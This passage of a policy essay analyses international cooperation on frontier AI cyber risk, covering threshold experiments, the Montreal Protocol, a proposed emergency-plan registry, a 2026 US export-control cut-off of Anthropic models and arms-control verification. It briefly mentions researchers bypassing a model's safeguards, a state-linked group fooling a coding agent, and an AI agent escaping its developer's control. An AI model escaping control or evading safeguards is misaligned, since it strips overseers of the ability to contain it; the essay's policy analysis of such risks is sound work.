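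*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and put them into a common pot. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group fell short of 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and announced how many chips they would contribute, but none of this was binding.

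If everyone buys 15 chips, the group just avoids the disaster. A player who then buys one chip fewer saves €1 but loses €0.05 from the pot and €15 from the disaster, so keeping the promise is better. Eight of ten groups avoided the disaster. In each of the two that failed, a single player had contributed far less than promised. When the players knew the limit but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the disaster.

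The results were very different when the limit was uncertain. A computerised wheel set the limit between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had paid, so only 200 chips guaranteed safety. Suppose the group is on course for 200 and one player buys one chip fewer. The player still saves €1 and loses €0.05 from the pot, but the risk of disaster rises by only one percentage point, which costs €0.15 on average, so the player now gains €0.80 for each chip withheld. Groups contributed about 77 chips on average, and all ten suffered the disaster. Players announced slightly larger contributions than players who knew the limit, but 82 per cent gave less than they had announced.

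The model also predicts how much uncertainty a group can stand. Cooperation can hold if the range of possible limits is no wider than:

widest tolerable range = loss from disaster ÷ (cost of an expensive chip − its payment to the buyer)

With these numbers, the dividing line is 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges on both sides of this line, with ten groups for each range.

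| Possible limits | Prediction | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Cooperation | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Cooperation | 4 of 10 for certain, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Collapse | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Collapse | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Collapse | None, though one group cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

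Widening the range of uncertainty from 10 chips to 20 turned partial success into complete failure. Researchers may therefore narrow the uncertainty about a danger for a long time before behaviour changes, and the change may then be large.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain limit cooperate more than groups facing no limit. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some experiments in which groups did better when they knew the probabilities, and others that found no significant difference.

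### How well the experiments fit AI

Mengesha argues that frontier AI has the same weakness, because developers and governments disagree about where unacceptable risk begins. The comparison is useful, but it fits some dangers better than others.

Fear of crossing a dangerous threshold is most useful for enforcing an agreement where a capability would make a large, sudden difference, such as guiding an amateur through making a pandemic pathogen. Even there, nobody knows how capable a model must be to do this in practice, and test scores give only a rough indication, so a state that keeps one model out of the agreement can tell itself that this one is probably still safe. Much cyber risk is more gradual. Each new model makes attacks somewhat cheaper, without an obvious point at which everything fails, so fear of a threshold does little to enforce an agreement there.

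Efforts also combine differently in AI than in the laboratory, where one player could make up for another by buying extra chips. If one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, extra restraint by the others can't make up for it. This reduces the temptation to cheat in the hope that somebody else will cover the shortfall, but it also allows one government that disbelieves the warning to undo the agreement.

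A larger potential loss may favour cooperation. If the students had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the widest tolerable range would have been about 105 chips, and the group facing limits between 100 and 200 could in theory have cooperated. Governments that feared a pandemic enough might therefore cooperate even with poor measurements. The differing beliefs that Mengesha observed are a problem here too, since the argument applies only to states that accept how bad the disaster would be.

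Negotiators could also agree on an artificial limit, such as a score on a test that national institutes run together. This would prevent arguments about whether a model had crossed the line. It would not restore the natural penalty, because nothing terrible happens at the moment a model reaches that score, so the states would have to impose a penalty themselves.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

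Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, even though the theory would predict few members and many free riders, because every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs.

Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade restrictions. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty. A country will want to join if it expects others to join and if losing that trade would cost it more than free riding would save.

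The ten-country example shows why that expectation matters. Suppose again that outsiders benefit from the common defence, but that members refuse to trade with them, and that each broken trading relationship costs both sides 4b². The second country to join would lose trade with eight others and net −22b², compared with 5.5b² if it stayed out, so no country wants to join early. From the eighth country on, joining is the better choice. The eighth would net 26b² by joining and 23.5b² by staying out, and the tenth 50b² against 45.5b².

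The Protocol handled the early stage with a minimum participation rule. It would take effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. In the example, the equivalent rule would start the agreement at seven members. Each would then net 15.5b², compared with 9.5b² under no agreement, and the remaining three would have good reason to join. A government could therefore ratify early without fear of being bound to an agreement with too few members to make joining worthwhile.

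Trade measures alone would have been harsh on poor countries, which had contributed little to the damage and needed cheap refrigeration. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund, paid for by the richer ones, to cover poor countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. A similar payment could help if one of the ten countries gained only a tenth as much from the common defence as the others. Contributing 10b would leave that country with a net loss of 40b², while staying out would give it a net gain of about 9b². The other nine could pay it 50b² to join. Each would pay about 5.6b² and gain 9.9b² from the extra defence.

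CFCs were an easier case than AI. Model weights are harder to stop at a border than a shipment of gas, because anyone who has them can copy them abroad within hours. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs that they could sell. However, governments can regulate the companies that supply chips and cloud computing, and they can restrict who sells AI services in large markets. Hassabis's proposal to make testing a condition of selling in the United States is a kind of trade measure.

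Such measures would work far better if both producer states took part. Members in the example also lose 4b² for every country they stop trading with, and a complete break between the American and Chinese technology industries would cost much more than most allies would accept. A minimum participation rule could prevent a release agreement from binding anyone until both countries have ratified it. This would protect each from having to hold back alone, but would also let either block the agreement indefinitely.

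Barrett and Dannenberg mention another approach that needs no punishment. The MARPOL treaty reduced oil discharges from tankers by setting a technical standard that became more valuable to each country as others adopted it. Safety institutes could aim for the same effect by accepting one another's test results. A developer that passed once could then sell in every participating country. Governments outside the agreement would see their companies paying for tests that no other country recognised.

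The payments are probably the easiest part of the Protocol to copy. A fund that helps poorer countries install repairs would be worth having even if the release agreement failed. It would also make trade measures easier to defend, because a country that refused to join could no longer say it couldn't afford to.

### A registry of plans

Mengesha's proposal is much less demanding than a treaty. He describes a "coordination gap", in which developers have written down how they will try to prevent disasters, but no one knows what the others would do after one. If a model escaped its developer's control, the company, its cloud provider and several governments might first discuss their options together during the emergency.

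He proposes closing the gap with a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps or conflicts. It could publish the scenarios but restrict access to the plans, because some of them would be useful to an attacker.

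Good plans could earn an organisation lighter regulation, public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they failed to act.

The registry could help a good deal with problems of pure coordination, at low cost. Suppose a cloud provider plans to shut down an escaped agent immediately, while a government's investigators plan to watch it for a day to learn what it has reached. Neither gains from surprising the other, and reading both plans in advance would expose the conflict. Before an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal, Australia could also have used the registry to check whether OpenAI had a deadline for reporting intrusions by its agents. States in a staged release could file the conditions under which each would end the delay early if an open model caught up.

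Free riding is a different problem, and Mengesha reads too much into the threshold experiments when he attributes the collapse of cooperation to players' uncertainty about what others would do. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a player who knows only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200 does better by cheating, even when certain that everyone else will contribute in full. The students in the experiments could also see one another's pledges, and most broke their own. Publishing plans would not have changed how much each student gained by contributing less.

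The bond could change that. In the experiment, keeping a promise would have been worthwhile if breaking it had meant losing more than €0.80 for each missing chip. A national authority can hold a company's money and decide when the company has forfeited it. Between states, both sides would have to trust whoever held the bond and be able to observe whatever triggered its forfeiture. Otherwise, a registry shared by rival governments would contain intentions that each government could drop when they no longer served its interests.

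Mengesha accepts that global agreement is unrealistic for now and suggests starting within single countries, between close partners such as Britain and the United States, or in one industry. He also notes that the registry could fail if organisations file impressive plans they can't carry out, treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, or press the panel to leave out scenarios that embarrass them. Regular exercises, which he counts among the minimum requirements, are the best protection against empty plans. For example, if a hospital promises to disconnect its old systems within an hour of a warning, the authority can send a test warning and time the response.

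## When the country that supplies the model can cut allies off

A government can file an excellent emergency plan and still be unable to carry it out if the plan relies on a model that another government controls. Pooling adds to this risk because the team best at finding flaws will probably use an American model. In the earlier best-shot example, with contributions of 10, 4 and 1, the other two countries are left with 4 if the first withdraws, and with less if the second country's team used the same model or its government had closed the team to save money.

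### The withdrawal of June 2026

In early June the United States seemed to have chosen a voluntary approach. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA to design a review of new models, Compliance Week reported. Developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before releasing it. The White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

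On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted defenders in Project Glasswing.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before the company provided either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models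 for everyone, while its older models kept working.

Americans therefore lost access along with everybody else. Businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task. Those that used the models through the big cloud companies also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. Glasswing's foreign partners lost a tool they were using to protect power, water and health systems. British users also lost Fable, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before the launch.

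On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline. The exemption covered the foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so an American power company could use Mythos again while foreign ones still could not.

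The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists Lutnick's conditions: Anthropic had to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic was still arranging Mythos access for its international partners on the day the controls ended.

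### The case for acting, and the law behind it

A report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, triggered the export control. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks called the export control a reluctant last resort and said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. The White House was also worried about China's access to the technology, according to risk analysts at RANE (2026).

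A government that believed Amazon's report could reasonably switch the model off first and examine the evidence afterwards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. If anyone with a Fable subscription could reach those abilities, attackers could have collected more flaws each day the investigation continued, and they would still have known about them after the shutdown. A group linked to the Chinese state had already fooled an Anthropic product in 2025.

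Anthropic disputed what the report showed. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique led Fable to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then gave the attack task to eight other models. All eight, including one of Anthropic's own small models and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, produced the same demonstration. If that is right, China already had everything the shutdown withheld from it. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back, but it named the models, so critics have a specific claim to check.

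Even if the government's account is accurate, its treatment of Mythos 5 is hard to defend. The bypass of Fable's safeguards mattered because it might have given the public capabilities that vetted partners already had permission to use. Taking Mythos from those partners did not repair the safeguards. Officials may have been unable to tell over a weekend which foreign partners were safe, which is a reason to check them in advance.

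The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It can impose this requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.

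Neither power is well suited to a worldwide ban on using a hosted model. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law was inadequate. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter covered Canadians and Danes. Tech Policy Press pointed out that lawmakers designed export controls for separate transfers of an identifiable item, not for a service that people can use at any time. Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework plausible on its face. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the immediate problem for allies is that they can't predict from American law when the next letter will come.

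### From country tiers to case-by-case permission

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had tried a more predictable system, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It put the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, under export control for the first time. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, and countries under arms embargoes got almost none. All other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, a step that Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) called unprecedented.

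Several allies in the middle tier objected, including Poland, a NATO member whose computer emergency team has since helped to protect router users everywhere. The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. Although the framework had faults, each government knew which tier it was in. The letter of June 2026 had no published criteria and, at first, no exceptions for allies.

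Since then, government permission has become part of the release process. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he didn't think the process was optimal. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to have Anthropic engineers on hand during testing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press describes the result as a licensing regime in all but name. The review is voluntary, but developers know that the Commerce Department can respond to a refusal with another letter.

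Allies may benefit from the review. If testers find a bypass before launch, delaying the model is much less disruptive than withdrawing it later, because nobody depends on it yet. But the executive order gives the United States control of the review, and Washington can use the same 30 days to decide which defenders get the model first.

### The dispute around the Ankara summit

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable's return. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, Trump arrived with unusual leverage because his government decided which allies could use the most capable models. EU institutions had publicly demanded access to Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could even evaluate it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt and that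 allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first. Stanciuc expected the issue to be discussed privately and hardly mentioned in the official proceedings.

The French president had already warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European AI. The law professor Christakis disagreed in *The Anthropic episode*, accepting that the American order might have been misguided or disproportionate but arguing that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally.

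Christakis is probably right about the motive, since the order also shut out Americans. But the motive matters less to an allied defence minister than he suggests. If a ministry loses its tools for 19 days, its networks are equally unprotected whether or not Washington meant to cut it off. The episode also showed Washington how quickly such an order takes effect.

Allies have gained more access since the summit, for example through OpenAI's work with NATO and European agencies. But allied defenders who want Anthropic's least restricted level of access still need approval from the US government.

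### Why one cut-off leads to substitutes

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used the term "weaponized interdependence" for the power that states gain from controlling the hubs of global networks. Their examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure. A state that controls a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

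Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to frontier AI, where the hubs are a handful of models and the clouds that serve them. The June order was an example of the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect has attracted less attention, but it matters for defence. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study misuse. If a ministry uses the model to look for vulnerabilities in its own tax system, a company under American jurisdiction holds a record of them. There is no evidence that Washington has exploited such records, but an ally might still prefer to search its most sensitive code elsewhere.

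Losing access to a model for 19 days could persuade a country to spend money on a fallback system for years, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose access to a frontier model is worth 100 a year to a country's defence, and a fallback system costs 10 a year and provides 60 per cent of the model's protection during a cut-off.

| Type of cut-off | What the fallback saves | Yearly chance at which it pays for itself |
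|---|---|---|
| 19 days in ordinary times | 3 | Never |
| 19 days during a major attack, when access is worth ten times as much | 31 | About 1 in 3 |
| A full year | 60 | 1 in 6 |

The fallback would not be worth its cost even if events like June's happened every year in quiet times. The case for building one depends on cut-offs that last longer or come at the worst moment. June's events gave little evidence of how harmful these would be, but made them seem more likely. A minister whose estimate of the chance of a year-long withdrawal rose from 1 in 50 before June to 1 in 5 afterwards would now build the fallback. Once it exists, the country needs the American model less, so a later promise of good behaviour won't win back all the business.

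CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warned that strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicted that countries would turn to Chinese AI. The outage was too short to test these predictions, and the two best precedents took more than a decade to unfold.

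### The McMahon Act

British scientists helped the United States build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in Quebec in 1943 to pool the work, and a year later they agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. They kept both agreements secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, in 1946. The Act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain.

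British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own atomic bomb. By 1951 the government had spent about £100 million on the project, mostly hidden from Parliament, and in October 1952 its scientists tested the bomb off Australia. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress amended the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. In practice this meant Britain, and the two governments signed their Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

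The cut-off led Britain to build a substitute, its own bomb, as Farrell and Newman's argument would predict. The bomb helped Britain recover its access, but so did the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, which made Congress keener to share with allies.

An ally cut off from AI starts in a worse position than Britain did when the McMahon Act cut it off from American nuclear research. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and took home what they had learned, whereas a customer of a hosted model has nothing to run once the service stops. Britain's bomb was also still useful years after it was built, while a frontier model falls behind within months. However, the McMahon Act kept Britain out for 12 years, and nobody has tested whether allies would pay for a serious substitute after an interruption of less than three weeks.

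### GPS and Galileo

The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until May 2000, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. European governments approved their own system, Galileo, in March 2002, over American objections. They expected to spend a little over €3 billion to develop and deploy it, with private investors paying a large share. The plan for private finance collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the funding. When Galileo's first services began in December 2016, press reports put the cost so far at about €10 billion.

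The United States never cut its European allies off from GPS, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo. They argue that it also encouraged Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. Their claim about Europe is slightly overstated, because Galileo's backers also wanted jobs and a share of the satellite industry. Fear of being cut off made the project easier to justify, but it might have gone ahead for industrial reasons alone.

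Galileo, Europe's equivalent of GPS, was expensive, but Europe could finish it, whereas frontier AI keeps advancing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020 and could reach $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Galileo's €10 billion would buy two or three such clusters, leaving nothing to replace the chips as they aged.

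Europe's Galileo satellite system and the American GPS back each other up. Modern phones use several satellite systems at once, so when Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most phones carried on with GPS. An ally that can switch between two AI models gets some of the same benefit without building either.

### What dependent states can do for themselves

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no dependent state can train a frontier model, and they recommend cheaper measures.

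One option is for a country to run a licensed or open-weight model on computers at home, which it can do for its ministries and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Much defence work, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier model. The chips would still be American in most cases, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. But an order like June's stops a model the supplier hosts within hours, while a ban on chip exports leaves the installed chips running for years.

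The model on those computers will usually be open-weight, since developers of closed models guard their weights closely. Open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and Kimi K3 appeared two weeks after Fable's return. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, so a ministry that downloads the weights but buys no hardware has no fallback.

This option has its own political risks. In July, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted a protest letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Beijing could also stop its developers from publishing future models. Woodward and Rogoyski sensibly advise countries to store weights they have lawfully obtained, instead of relying on a download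 site, and to practise switching to them. But a stored model becomes outdated, and someone has to check it for hidden faults before it is used in a power grid.

Small states can share these costs by pooling resources regionally. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion through its InvestAI programme, part of it for four or five computing centres with about 100,000 chips each. Members can deny computing time to countries that don't pay, so such a pool can hold together with more than the three members that the theory allows for a defence that also benefits countries that don't pay. Members can also exclude a country that leaves. After Britain left the EU, it lost its place in Galileo's encrypted service for governments, despite having helped to build the system. It set aside £92 million to plan a replacement and gave up the idea in 2020. Before joining an AI pool, a country should agree with the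 other members on what it would keep if it left.

Basic security is the cheapest of these measures, and no foreign government can withdraw it. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a poor country almost certainly gets more protection today from spending a pound on patching, passwords and monitoring than from spending it on training models. The choice between basic security and a modest fallback model is closer, and I expect it depends on whether the country has staff who can act on what the model finds. A country without such staff should hire them before it invests in a fallback model.

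None of this gives a country the best models. Britain has a well-funded testing institute and plans to increase its public computing power twentyfold by 2030, but its largest AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore regard Britain's remaining exposure as mainly a diplomatic problem. They recommend negotiating assurances like those governments use for energy supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, consultation before they are imposed, exceptions for allies and remedies if access stops.

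### What would make a guarantee credible

A promise between leaders is too weak. Roosevelt and Churchill promised each other continued nuclear collaboration, and Congress ended the collaboration without knowing about the promise. The 1958 agreement has lasted because Congress first changed the law to allow it. A guarantee on AI should likewise be based on a statute, so that a commerce secretary can't override it by letter.

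The guarantee should also cover named organisations that both governments have vetted before any emergency. Anthropic shut everyone out in June because it couldn't separate groups of users in time. If its systems had already held a list of allied cyber agencies, hospitals and power companies, it could have closed Fable to the public and kept those organisations connected. This is the most useful change for the effort it takes, and developers could start on it without waiting for a treaty.

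No American government would promise allies access in all circumstances, and such a promise wouldn't be credible. A stolen account at an allied agency, for example, could justify stopping that agency's access within the hour. The agreement could allow an emergency suspension but make it expire after, say, seven days unless Washington gave its reasons to the affected governments in confidence. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, observes that the United States has no trusted standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models. It would need to create one before it could give such reasons consistently.

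The producer state must also lose something if it breaks the guarantee. Allies have more bargaining power than their complaints suggest. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, and Britain's institute tests American models with a skill the American government evidently values. Threatening to withhold these in a crisis would also hurt the allies, just as threatening to expel a member from a defensive alliance hurts the other members. It would be safer for the developer or its government to deposit money with a neutral bank and lose a fixed sum for each day of unjustified suspension.

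The strongest guarantee would be a copy of the model on allied soil, in a secure government data centre, with permission to keep using it during a dispute. Washington would rightly worry that someone might steal the weights, because nobody could recall them afterwards. It might accept that risk for a slightly older model. In the invented example, a country stops needing its own fallback once it believes that the yearly chance of a long cut-off is below 1 in 6. An older model that Washington cannot switch off might do more to convince a minister of that than a firmer promise about the newest one.

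## Cooperating with a rival: dual-use tools, secrecy and verification

A staged release gains much more time if China takes part, but the United States and China would have to cooperate over tools that each could use against the other. A copy of an older model on allied soil might reassure Britain or Poland, but no American government would put one in a data centre in Beijing.

### The security dilemma

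The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that only want to be safe can end up threatening each other. Much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. The others arm in response, and the first state then has more to fear than before.

Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and mild when both conditions are reversed. A fortress worries the neighbours less than a tank does because a fortress can't cross the border.

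A model that searches software for flaws can be used for both defence and attack. The model that found the wolfSSL flaw also wrote an attack that exploits it. American companies are using their early access to repair their networks, while many Chinese networks remain unrepaired. Officials in Beijing cannot tell whether American spies are using the same model to break into those networks.

Rivals can learn more about a government's intentions from what it does with software flaws than from the tool itself. After MikroTik fixed the flaws that CERT Polska reported, no spy could use them against an updated router, including spies working for Poland's allies. A state that regularly gives up flaws in this way provides some evidence that it wants the tool for defence, but the evidence is incomplete because outsiders can't count the flaws it keeps. The United States has a formal process for deciding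 which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own agencies. Since 2021, Chinese law has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days, so Beijing learns of them early.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

During the Cold War, even purely defensive equipment caused alarm. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 the two countries lowered the limit to one site each.

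An example with invented numbers shows why they limited defences. Suppose each country has 1,000 nuclear warheads and enough interceptors to stop 100. If one country fires all its warheads at the other, 900 get through, so the victim's interceptors hardly help. But if the attack destroys nine-tenths of the victim's warheads before launch, the victim can fire back only 100, and the attacker's interceptors stop all of them.

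The interceptors are therefore worth far more to the country that strikes first. In a crisis, each government might attack because it feared the other was about to. In calmer times, each would build more warheads to ensure enough survived. The two countries limited interceptors, which left both open to retaliation and made a first strike suicidal for either.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought disarmament and an advantage over the Soviet Union, as well as stability, when it negotiated the treaty. This may have helped the treaty, since officials who cared little about stability had other reasons to support it.

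In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He argued that the treaty, which Nixon had signed with the Soviet Union, stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. Russia responded the day after the withdrawal by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. The immediate arms race that some had predicted did not happen, and the two countries had already signed new limits on warheads in May. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences, and he blamed the American withdrawal.

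Pooled cyber defence is partly like missile defence. If the United States and its allies repaired their own networks while China's stayed vulnerable, they could launch a cyber attack with less fear of retaliation. Repairs to shared software are different because they also protect Chinese computers. An alliance that wants to avoid alarming China should therefore release these repairs to everyone on the same day. It will also have to repair code that only its own governments use. Beijing may dislike this, but it would be unreasonable to ask a country to leave its hospitals unpatched for the sake of stability.

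### What rivals can safely share

Some kinds of help are much easier to turn into an attack than others.

| What one rival gives the other | How much it helps an attacker | A sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Little, if they leave out how the intrusion worked | Send them immediately |
| Safety methods | Little for containment, more for methods of detecting misuse | Share containment first |
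| Test results | Little for scores, a lot for records of successful attacks | Share scores and general procedures |
| Repaired flaws | Some, until users install the repair | Publish to everyone on the same day |
| Access to a model with few safeguards | A great deal | Don't share |

Methods for isolating dangerous tests are probably the best ones to share first. They don't help anyone attack, and an agent that escapes from a Chinese laboratory could do as much damage in America as one that escapes from an American laboratory. Sharing methods for spotting misuse needs more care, because attackers could use them to avoid detection. Knowing what Anthropic looks for could have helped the group linked to the Chinese state that fooled the company's coding agent in 2025.

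The British and American institutes have shown how to publish test results safely. Their assessment of Kimi K3 reported the model's scores but left out the attacks it wrote. In biology, even the test questions can be hazardous, because a good question may point towards a dangerous experiment. Rivals could compare how they design such tests without exchanging the questions.

Unrepaired flaws are the hardest case. Suppose an American team finds one in a Chinese company's router. If it tells the manufacturer, the Chinese government will hear within two days and could use the flaw before a repair exists, but staying silent leaves everyone who owns the router exposed. The team should usually tell the manufacturer, since no one else can repair the router properly and many of the people at risk are Chinese. It could reasonably warn American hospitals at the same time.

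Most of these exchanges need little trust. A government can test a repair for itself, and a false warning wastes only some of its time. But it can't test a rival's promise to hold back a model in the same way, so agreements on release depend on verification, which is how each side checks that the other is keeping its word.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its economic output on armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors checking for cheating would see other things too. They find the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove it isn't cheating by allowing inspections.

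In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. If it keeps an agreement not to arm, it gets a reward, such as better terms in the two states' other disputes. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the state will comply if:

[s + d × (1 − s)] × reward ≥ s × gain from succeeding − cost of trying

Here s is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects a programme that hasn't succeeded yet. The left side is what the cheat expects to lose, because the reward stops if the programme is caught or if it succeeds and everyone finds out. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain.

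Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is worth 20, a successful programme is worth 100 and trying costs 1. To make cheating unattractive, monitoring must catch at least 39 per cent of attempts if the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least 94 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and it rises steeply for weapons that a state can build quickly.

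There is also a maximum, which they call the security requirement. Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. Suppose inspections thorough enough to catch 70 per cent of attempts would also reveal where to aim. The two states could then control the slower weapon with inspections that catch between 39 and 70 per cent of attempts, but no level of inspection would work for the faster one.

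Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could see the work. They could not agree to limit aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but Britain feared that they would also discover how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

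Iraq faced the same trade-off in the 1990s. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

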